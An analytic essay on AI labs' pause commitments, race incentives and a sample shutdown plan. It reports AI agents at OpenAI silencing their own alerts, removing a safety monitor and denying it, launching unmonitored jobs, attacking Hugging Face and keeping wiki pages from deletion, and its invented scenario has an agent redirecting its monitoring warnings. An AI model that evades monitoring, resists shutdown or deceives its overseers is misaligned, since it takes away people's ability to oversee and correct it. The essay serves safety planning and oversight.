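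Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then urge the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers believed the promise to pause was binding.

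Anthropic credits the policy with speeding up its work on classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. These classifiers were part of the ASL-3 safeguards it activated in May 2025. Anthropic could put those safeguards in place itself, but it expected the higher levels, which it had left largely undefined, to need protection that no company could provide alone. It cites a RAND report that found that stopping the most capable states from stealing model weights is "currently not possible".

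Version 3.0 moved requirements of this kind into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It replaced the promise to pause with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding public goals. One goal was to build a system that finds ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A public goal can evidently motivate a company to do difficult research, but it may work less well for a pause, because pausing doesn't produce anything the company can sell.

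Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, guarantees the full Risk Reports to at least 200 people inside the company, instead of to all staff with regular clearance as before. The rest receive a version with minimal redactions.

GovAI points out that the rewrite also reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards for future models and could weaken them if competitors had none. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. As a result, the company now mostly has to justify stopping rather than continuing.

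### When Anthropic would still have to stop

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
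| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a close competitor with poor safeguards, the situation Anthropic worries about most, and nothing in the appendix requires a delay in that case. The first two promises also apply only when the evidence about competitors is clear or strong, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell. So when Anthropic is uncertain, its promise usually doesn't apply. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, by contrast, requires staff to pause when they are unsure.

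The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. A model that could help someone start an epidemic but could not do this research would not trigger the first two promises.

The policy has a separate rule for what Anthropic calls marginal risk. If its scientists conclude that a new model significantly helps weapon makers, but a rival already sells one that helps them just as much, Anthropic could argue that its own release adds little danger. If it relies on this argument while the risk across the industry is high, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

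The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and decide whether to go ahead. When marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve the report. This is a check on the company's leadership because people who do not run the business can refuse. But the reports come out months apart and mainly cover models already in use, so the trustees could be voting on a model months after customers started using it.

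Version 2 of the policy also promised exercises for incidents, but version 3.4 does not. Anthropic may still run these exercises. Its Frontier Compliance Framework would be the natural place for the promise, but California's law does not require exercises. Competition is a weak reason to drop the promise from the voluntary policy, since a company can rehearse a shutdown on an old model without losing any of its lead.

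### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. An unconditional promise to pause could therefore increase the danger.

The overall danger depends on all developers, but it is partly a sum of separate dangers, and a company that stops removes its own. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent. If one stops and the others don't change, it falls to 7.8 percent. The pause increases the overall chance of catastrophe only if it raises the chance for each of the other four above about 2.5 percent. If the company that stopped had been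 more careful than the rest, with a 1 percent chance, a rise to about 2.25 percent would be enough. Anthropic's argument is strongest for the most careful developer, but even then it holds only if the pause makes the others noticeably more dangerous.

The most capable companies set the pace, and they are not necessarily the least careful. OpenAI, for example, halted some of its most advanced work several times in 2026. A pause by Anthropic might give rivals more customers and researchers, but it might also ease some of the pressure on them to hurry.

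In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This is a good answer to the fear that an American slowdown would give China the lead, but it is weaker support for a pause by Anthropic alone, because Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI and Google.

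The argument also depends on nobody following Anthropic's example. GovAI thinks that a pause could have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. Anthropic replies that, in its experience, the evidence has been too ambiguous to persuade anyone. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

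This is the most convincing part of Anthropic's case because it describes something that happened, but it is a weaker reason for removing the promise altogether. Early evidence of a new danger is nearly always ambiguous, so a company that stops only when it can convince its competitors will usually stop late.

The old policy also gave staff a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company into enormous expense. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report a high risk without having to stop. This makes it easier to report risks honestly, but the reports may not change what the company does.

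### What the critics answer

GovAI at first disliked the new policy but later viewed it more favourably, partly because it already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. It prefers an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would break. But it worries that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

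It also suggests promises that Anthropic could have kept without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability level. Anthropic's argument doesn't justify refusing these, since neither would give anyone much of a lead.

Trust is harder to repair. A company that can rewrite its promise whenever the promise becomes hard to keep has not bound itself, and people who relied on the 2023 wording will have less faith in the next promise. GovAI reports complaints that Anthropic had made the promise look more binding than it was, and says that some people now trust its commitments less. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the company faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. The criticism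 is good evidence that Anthropic has lost credibility, but it doesn't show whether pausing alone would make the world safer.

Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe AI could be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no reason to think Anthropic would notice this and then stop. The objection is fair, because the 2023 policy at least had thresholds and required tests, whereas this assurance depends on what the company's leaders come to believe.

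Anthropic can instead point to its conduct. Amodei has written that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of its lead. On November 30 he announced the six-week delay to the next training run. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

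Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that no outsider saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. The company had also released two updated models on November 9, so the delay did not affect what it was selling that month. But Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on October 26. A false statement in a prospectus would have been legally risky, so the delay was probably real.

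The delay was also fairly painless. Nolan reports that the shares jumped on the news. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7 percent but notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. These delays show that Anthropic sometimes slows down even when no promise forces it to, but they reveal little about what it would do if investors punished it for waiting.

### Binding promises and room for judgement

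Precommitment means binding oneself now to a later action so that it is harder to avoid. It protects a decision from pressure, but it also forces the company to act even when circumstances have made the action a mistake.

Suppose that a trigger for pausing is right half the time, and that a justified pause gains society $1 billion while an unjustified one loses it $600 million. If a company always pauses when the trigger fires, the average gain is $200 million each time. A company that is free to decide can skip every unjustified pause if its judgement is perfect, but it may also give in to pressure and skip some justified ones. If it carries out a share *x* of the justified pauses, the average gain is $500 million × *x*. Freedom to decide is therefore better only when *x* exceeds 40 percent. If the company always gives in to pressure, *x* is zero and the option to pause is worth nothing.

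Anthropic's supporters and critics disagree mostly about *x*. A company's past pauses are some evidence about it, but the pressure on the company changes. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 19, 2026, and it has not yet had to withhold a finished, profitable model for a year while a rival sold a similar one.

A company could take a middle course between a rigid promise and complete freedom by pausing automatically when the trigger is met and letting people outside management end the pause early. If those people judge well, this would avoid many of the unjustified pauses without relying on executives to resist pressure. Anthropic's marginal-risk rule already gives its trustees a vote, but it would protect the option to pause much better if they had to vote before a release.

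### When a rival may release first

Competition can also eliminate the value of waiting. In the earlier release example, a model has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous. Releasing it now is worth $300 million, and waiting for a perfect test is worth $720 million.

Now suppose that a rival with an equally risky model releases first with probability *q* during the wait, and that the developer could prevent this by releasing now. If the rival goes first, the developer gains nothing and the world bears an expected harm of 0.1 × 600 = 60. Waiting is then worth 72(1 − *q*) − 60*q*, which falls below 30 when *q* exceeds about 0.32. If the developer puts *q* at 0.5, waiting is worth only 6.

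This calculation supports Anthropic's argument, but it depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that an early release stops the rival from releasing its model. If the rival would release anyway, the expected harm of 60*q* occurs whether or not the developer waits, so it no longer affects the choice. The second is that the rival's model benefits nobody. But the example counted gains to everyone affected, and customers would benefit from a safe model whoever made it.

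| Assumptions about the rival | Release now | Wait | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early release stops it, and its model benefits nobody | 30 | 72 − 132*q* | *q* is below 0.32 |
| It releases anyway, and if it goes first the developer gains nothing | 30 − 60*q* | 72 − 132*q* | *q* is below 0.58 |
| It releases anyway, and the developer can still release later | 30 − 60*q* | 72 − 60*q* | Always |
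| An early release stops it, but its model would be just as beneficial | 30 | 72 − 42*q* | *q* is below 1 |

The third row looks most like the present market, in which companies release competing models within weeks of one another and customers use several. A race is a good reason to release early only if going first keeps out a rival or the winner takes nearly everything. The result also changes if the rival is more careless. In the last row, if the rival's model had a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, its release would be worth −40 instead of 30, and waiting would be better only when *q* was below about 0.38.

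Anthropic claims that staying at the front lets it make the whole industry safer, not that its releases stop anyone. The third row also provides a test of this claim. If the rival is certain to release, the developer should release now only if the influence it keeps by doing so would prevent at least 70 percent of the rival's expected harm. A leading company would hardly lose that much influence by delaying a few months. It might if it paused for several years, so Anthropic's argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one.

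### Tan's race model

The harm from the rival dropped out of the second and third rows because it was the same whatever the developer did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a theory of AI races on this effect. The theory concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the intellectual work that people can.

Tan finds that a larger possible loss does not make a company wait longer before an irreversible step if the loss falls on every competitor. Economists usually expect larger possible losses to lead to longer waits. In a simplified version with two developers, the first to deploy AGI wins $100 billion and the other gets nothing, but there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them $1.5 trillion. In billions of dollars, going first is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −60, and letting the other go first is worth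 −0.1 × 1,500 = −150. Each developer therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off if neither did. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, going first would still be better by $90 billion.

In the full model, the value of AGI fluctuates randomly over time, and deployment becomes safer the longer researchers work on it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) summarises the result as two thresholds for the value of AGI. Above the first, a developer would rather go first than second, and above the second, deployment is worth its risk. A worse catastrophe raises the second threshold but doesn't affect the first, so when the catastrophe is bad enough, there is a range between them in which developers race even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

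Such results depend on strong assumptions. The competitors are identical, the loser gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe hurts both equally, whoever causes it. The race is also already under way, so each assumes that the other will deploy. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, a severe enough catastrophe makes mutual restraint stable. Whether fear can stop a race may therefore depend on whether the competitors still believe that the others might hold back.

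Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. The events of 2026 suggest otherwise, since OpenAI stopped some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in and Amodei called for a general slowdown that September. But these companies were not one step from a winner-take-all prize, so Tan's model may describe the last stage of a race better than the present one.

It also suggests ways to change the incentives. One way is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm, and Tan calculates that liability of twice each player's loss would be enough. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability deters least when the harm is greatest. Another way is to share the prize. In the simplified version, going first has no advantage if the loser receives half. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism* proposes a voluntary scheme that would use part of the race's gains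 to speed up safety research. A developer that expects to win has the least reason to join, so the best time to agree is before anyone knows who will win.

### Pausing together

Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga proposed a more direct remedy, coordinated pausing, in 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how it would work. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it. The other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models, and nobody publishes the related research. Work resumes once the companies have adequate safeguards.

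In the first row of the earlier table, an agreement that reduced *q* from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the value of waiting from 6 to about 59. A company would also lose less by reporting a bad test result, because it would no longer be stopping alone. Enforcement is the weak point, because a company could hide a failed test, and a company that was behind could exaggerate one to stop the leader. An outside evaluator who tests every company's models would make both harder.

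Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint pause because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* finds little antitrust concern if each company pauses voluntarily. A contract requiring them all to pause could attract more scrutiny, because the sellers' agreement would make customers wait for better models. The companies would have a better defence if the agreement covered only models that failed a published test and if it ended when the danger did. A law requiring the pause should avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

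Publishing a rule and hoping that others adopt it is legally safer than signing a contract, but the rule is easier to abandon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a rule of this kind in November 2026. Each developer would adopt common limits, based partly on pre-training loss, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

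This is again a promise to stop at a threshold, with a numerical limit on loss in place of the ambiguous capability levels that Anthropic abandoned. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds for Anthropic that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures from Kaplan's article. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capabilities. The later o3 scored 149 despite a worse loss of 0.902, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

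In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still consider such a limit worthwhile as part of a larger scheme. They warn that developers could get around it, for example by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and therefore predicts ordinary text badly. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability scores after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. A combination is harder to cheat but brings back some of the ambiguity, because the measures may disagree and someone has to decide which counts.

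Kaplan also recommends that developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days on its own, with an exemption for safety and security work, and wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much longer the company is willing to wait if its competitors have to wait too.

In a joint pause, each company would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a developer divides its computing power and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. An evaluator with access to the computing records would notice a large training run that was supposed to be on hold, which would answer Tech Trenches' complaint about a pause that nobody can see.

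So far, outsiders see much more than they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, but that METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A similar arrangement might be enough to verify a pause, since competitors only need to know whether a training run has stopped, and an evaluator can confirm that without revealing how the model works.

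## What the cases imply for a developer's plan

Whether a developer pauses while its rivals carry on depends on strategy. A contingency plan also has to work on an ordinary night, when staff only need to know what to switch off and who is allowed to do it. The table compares nine cases in which people had to stop a dangerous process or close a failing company.

| Case | What set off the response | Who could stop it | Were the means ready? | Time to stop | Rehearsed? |
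|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Alert about a different attack | Security staff | Partly, with no full list of copies | Ten days to the last copy | None reported |
| OpenAI, September 20, 2026 | Monitoring alert | Staff on duty | Yes, but the automatic stop failed | Two and a half hours | None reported |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Users' complaints after release | OpenAI | Yes, the previous version | About a day | None reported |
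| Anthropic, June 2026 | Government order | Anthropic | Yes | Under five hours | None reported |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Instruments, which operators misread | Operators | Yes, but they cut back the cooling | More than two hours | No plans in nearby communities |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Loss of power | Plant staff | Only in part | Too late for three cores | Yes, but not for this kind of accident |
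| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Explosion | BP and Transocean | No quick method | 87 days | No full-scale capping drill |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Growing losses | Engineers, without guidance | Yes, they could disconnect | About 45 minutes | No procedure to rehearse |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Run on deposits | Regulators | Yes | One day | Yes |

Knight's engineers and OpenAI's staff on September 20 could have stopped the activity much sooner with the means they had. At Fukushima and in the Gulf of Mexico, even an instant decision would have achieved little without better equipment. A developer therefore needs a working switch, a clear rule for using it, and staff who feel entitled to use it.

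The last column is weaker evidence. Regulators had rehearsed and closed Silicon Valley Bank the morning after the run, but they also close banks routinely, so rehearsal may not explain their speed. The table also over-represents failures, since a shutdown that works in two minutes rarely leads to an inquiry.

### A plan in eight parts

The sample clauses below are for a developer that trains its own models and sells access to them. The time limits are first guesses, and the developer should correct them after its first drills.

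The first part defines severity, so that staff can classify an alert before they understand it:

> An incident is Class 1 if one of three controls may have failed: network isolation, monitoring, or the ability to stop a run. It is Class 2 if two may have failed, and Class 3 if all three may have failed or a copy of the weights may be outside the company. An incident of any class triggers a page to the security team.

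The classes follow the nuclear industry's practice of counting failed barriers. Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show why a developer should count them too, instead of waiting for harm. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that one agent suppressed its own security alerts on October 3, and another removed a safety monitor on October 6 and then denied it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that neither incident received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately. Under the specimen clause, the team would have been paged as soon as anyone noticed either incident.

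Gruetzemacher also proposes three classes, but his are too broad for this purpose because almost everything a developer can do by itself falls into the lowest one. That class includes automatic kill switches and isolating particular systems, and the next includes splitting up a country's networks.

The plan should also list scenarios, such as stolen weights, an attack on another company, a powerful jailbreak, a government order and bankruptcy. Fukushima's planners left out the accident that happened, so staff should prepare for losing their console, monitoring or chat system, whatever the cause.

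The second part sets the triggers:

> The shift lead pauses an activity if an agent alters its own monitoring, if an assumption in the safety case proves false, or if a large unexplained transfer leaves the network. If pausing would lose no work, the lead pauses before anyone checks the alert. Otherwise, staff first have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false.

NDTV Profit quotes two assumptions from OpenAI's safety case for the September run: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second held. Monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). But one false assumption should be enough to stop a run, because the developer approved the run based on both.

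The third part gives a named person the authority to stop:

> The shift lead may stop any training run, test or internal agent without asking anyone, and must do so when a trigger occurs. If the shift lead does not answer within five minutes, the duty passes to the next person on the rota. The company will not penalise anyone for a stop made in good faith.

A nuclear plant's shift manager has a similar duty. The word "must" matters because permission alone may not be enough. When the automatic stop failed on September 20, it was unclear whether staff were supposed to stop the run by hand, according to Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

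Withdrawing a model from customers does more damage than pausing research, so the developer may want a second opinion. The shift lead could restrict the model immediately and call three named executives, any of whom could order a full withdrawal. If none answered within 15 minutes, the shift lead would decide. The plan should also name someone to receive orders from outside the company. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system.

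The fourth part covers the means of stopping:

> Before a training run begins, engineers must show that two methods can each stop every copy of the model. The methods share no software or passwords. Engineers test both every month and after any change. The security team keeps a list of all copies, including derived models and jobs that agents have started.

Developers need to test after every change because BP's engineers spent days operating the wrong ram after an unrecorded change to the plumbing. The list has to include jobs started by agents, because OpenAI has found several cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring turned off. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans to require a safety case for monitoring every category of work and to automatically shut down any work that falls short.

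Experts cited by Stan doubt that a single kill switch would be enough. Large models run in many data centres, designed so that no single fault stops the service, and the developer may not control all of them. The second method may therefore require a contract with a cloud company as well as a physical way to disconnect the machines. California's governor ordered state officials in September to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works, and the checks may prove more valuable than the switch itself.

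The fifth part keeps essential work going:

Under the plan these cases imply, every critical customer has an older model, tested for the failed model's fault, that can take over within an hour. Investigators can work without the failed model or anything derived from it. A trust holds enough money to guard the weights and pay essential safety staff for a year.

The software company Cosmic moved its customers to another Claude model without downtime in June 2026, so the first sentence is realistic for at least some software. The clause also affects the decision to stop, because a fallback that halves the losses from a shutdown also halves the probability of serious harm needed to justify it. The money is for a situation like that of Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary, which could not have lasted long without its parent's systems.

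The sixth part deals with telling others:

> Within 30 minutes of a Class 2 or 3 declaration, someone who is not running the shutdown calls every organisation the model may have affected. The caller explains what staff know and what the organisation should do, even if the cause is still unknown. If an incident of any class affects outsiders, someone must call them the same day.

Nuclear plants have only 15 minutes to notify the authorities. The last sentence is for incidents that look minor from inside the company, such as the takeover of a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by agents on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published their findings.

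The seventh part requires exercises:

> Twice a year, an outside evaluator disables the automatic stop on a run of an old model without warning the staff on duty. The evaluator times the response from the alert until the last copy stops, and the developer publishes the result. If the response takes more than 30 minutes, the developer may not begin any large training run until the same staff pass a repeat test.

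This clause follows the example of the unannounced capping drills of 2023. Using an old AI model makes the exercise safer, and the evaluator should keep a separate way to end it. The penalty matters because Silicon Valley Bank was able to go a year without testing its emergency borrowing and did not have to stop any of its activities.

The last part sets the conditions for resuming:

> Work resumes once engineers have reproduced the failure, shown that the repair prevents it and found no similar behaviour in new tests. Someone outside the project must agree in writing. The same conditions apply to releasing any version of the model. After two failed repairs, the developer retires the model.

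In July 2026 OpenAI repaired its package service and restarted tests with models that still tended to break into systems. In September the company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Almost any repair could satisfy that condition. The conditions in OpenAI's incident report were more specific.

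A developer can retire a model without abandoning the research. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a new training run, with improvements to alignment, to replace the one it gave up in September.

### An ambiguous alert at night

Suppose a developer has 400 agents working on its internal software, all copies of one research model. The developer plans to release a version of that model on Friday morning.

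At 1:40 a.m. on Tuesday, a monitor that watches for changes to the main monitoring system raises an alert. An agent has edited a settings file, and warnings about its group of 60 agents now go to an address nobody reads. The agent wrote that it made the change because the old address kept returning errors, and the logs show those errors. The agent may have been fixing the fault or using it as an excuse.

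The shift lead reads the alert at 1:43. The agent has altered its own monitoring, so under the trigger clause she declares Class 1 without having to judge its motives. She pauses all 60 agents before investigating, because they can resume later from where they stopped.

The plan does not specify whether to freeze the other 340, so she has to decide. Freezing them until morning would cost about $200,000. Assuming that would prevent $100 million in harm if the model is trying to escape oversight, she should freeze them if the chance that it is trying is above 0.2 percent. She can't honestly estimate a lower chance than that, so she freezes them too.

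By 1:50, 396 agents have stopped but four are still running. Another agent had started those four outside the usual system, without monitoring. The ability to stop agents may now have failed too, which makes this Class 2, and the clause on means allows her a second method, cutting power to the machines. That would erase whatever the four agents hold in memory, which investigators would like to see. The plan has no rule about preserving evidence, and she decides not to spend another ten minutes saving the memory. The last agent stops at 2:02, 22 minutes after the alert.

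The notification clause requires calls by 2:20. Network records show that one of the four agents contacted an outside site that hosts software. The agent may only have downloaded a public file, but the clause covers anyone the model *may* have affected, so a colleague calls the site's night desk. It is less clear whether he should also call the cloud company, but he does, because its staff can check for jobs that the developer has missed.

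At 3:00 the investigators find that their usual assistant runs on the same research model. The fallback clause rules it out, so they use an older model and read the most important logs themselves. They treat the agent's explanation as a lead, not as evidence, because OpenAI's agent gave a false answer in October when its user asked directly about the missing monitor.

By 8:00 they have rerun the agent 400 times in a sealed environment, starting just before it edited the file. The old address returns errors in half the runs and works in the other half. OpenAI planned similar comparisons after its October incidents, to learn whether its models misunderstand monitoring or tend to evade it. In this invented case, the agent redirects the warnings in 40 of the 200 runs with errors and in three of the 200 without. The errors therefore explain most of the behaviour. Nobody can explain the three redirections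 that happened without errors, and with so few, the true rate without errors could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 percent.

At 10:00 the managers meet about Friday's release. The product manager argues that the release version has had more safety training and that customers' agents cannot edit the developer's monitoring. Both points may be true, but the clause on resuming applies to every version, so the release cannot go ahead unless engineers meet the clause's conditions, which they will not do by Friday.

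How long to wait is a matter of judgement. Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost $40 million, and releasing a model that evades oversight would cause $2 billion of harm that a rollback could not prevent. If the tests would catch half of such models, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, waiting is worthwhile when the chance that this model evades oversight exceeds 4 percent. The unexplained runs make an estimate below that hard to defend. But if the tests would catch only one such model in twenty, the threshold would rise to 40 percent. The managers should therefore ask which test could change their minds before they choose a new date.

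A developer can also cancel a release. OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests (Engadget, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*).

The company's lawyers also have to decide whether California's law requires a report. The agent may have deceived its monitors, but that is reportable only if the episode also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The plan can require a decision by Wednesday to leave time to meet the 15-day limit, but it can't determine in advance what the lawyers should decide.

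### Where the other industries mislead

Unlike leaking oil, a model may react to efforts to stop it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that when the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. A gradual shutdown would give a capable model a similar opportunity to react. Responders should therefore stop all copies at once and discuss the incident where the model cannot read their messages.

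This conflicts with Gruetzemacher's advice to escalate step by step against a model that resists. His advice suits power grids and national networks, where each step hurts many people and needs its own authorisation. A developer loses relatively little by going straight to the last step on its own research machines.

A second difference is that an AI can run as many copies, while a capping stack mostly finishes the job by closing one well. In July 2026, according to METR, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the improvised message board, and 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping 99 percent of the 1,200 would have left about 12 running. The agents also left tools in storage that agents running on another model later used. The plan should therefore count an incident as contained only when staff have accounted for every copy and sealed off any storage the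 agents could write to.

The nuclear industry's time limits may also be too long for AI. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the week METR studied, or about seven a minute. OpenAI recounts that one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another sent it a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding a concern, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to pause the activity, so a pause could take an hour. For Class 2 and 3, the plan should have software stop the activity immediately and leave only the restart to people. OpenAI has a similar long-term goal for severe incidents.

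But faster switches would not have solved everything. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so even a slow committee would have had time to act. The plan therefore also needs a weekly meeting where research and security staff review unexplained minor incidents.

An AI that investigates a failed model may have the same faults as the model. Responders in other industries seldom face this problem; the fire engines at Fukushima, for example, did not share the reactors' faults. In OpenAI's October 3 incident, a second agent warned against silencing the alerts, then silenced them when the first agent changed its position. In the October 6 incident, both agents treated a loosened instruction as permission to remove the monitor. A second copy of a model is therefore a poor check on the first. The plan should require an investigating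 model from a different training run, preferably another developer's, and responders should run one of the two yearly exercises without AI. They will work more slowly without it, so the developer needs enough of them.

AI developers have no record of past catastrophes from which to set their thresholds, whereas London's engineers can estimate extreme tides from measurements and oil companies can study real blowouts. Three years without an AI catastrophe would reveal little about the risk, because at the usual 95 percent confidence level such a record could not rule out a yearly chance as high as 63 percent. A developer therefore has to learn from smaller failures. It should record which barriers failed in every incident, including harmless ones, and revise its classes and triggers at least every three months. In the invented case, the record should include the four agents that ignored the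 pause, even if the edited settings file turns out to have been an honest repair.
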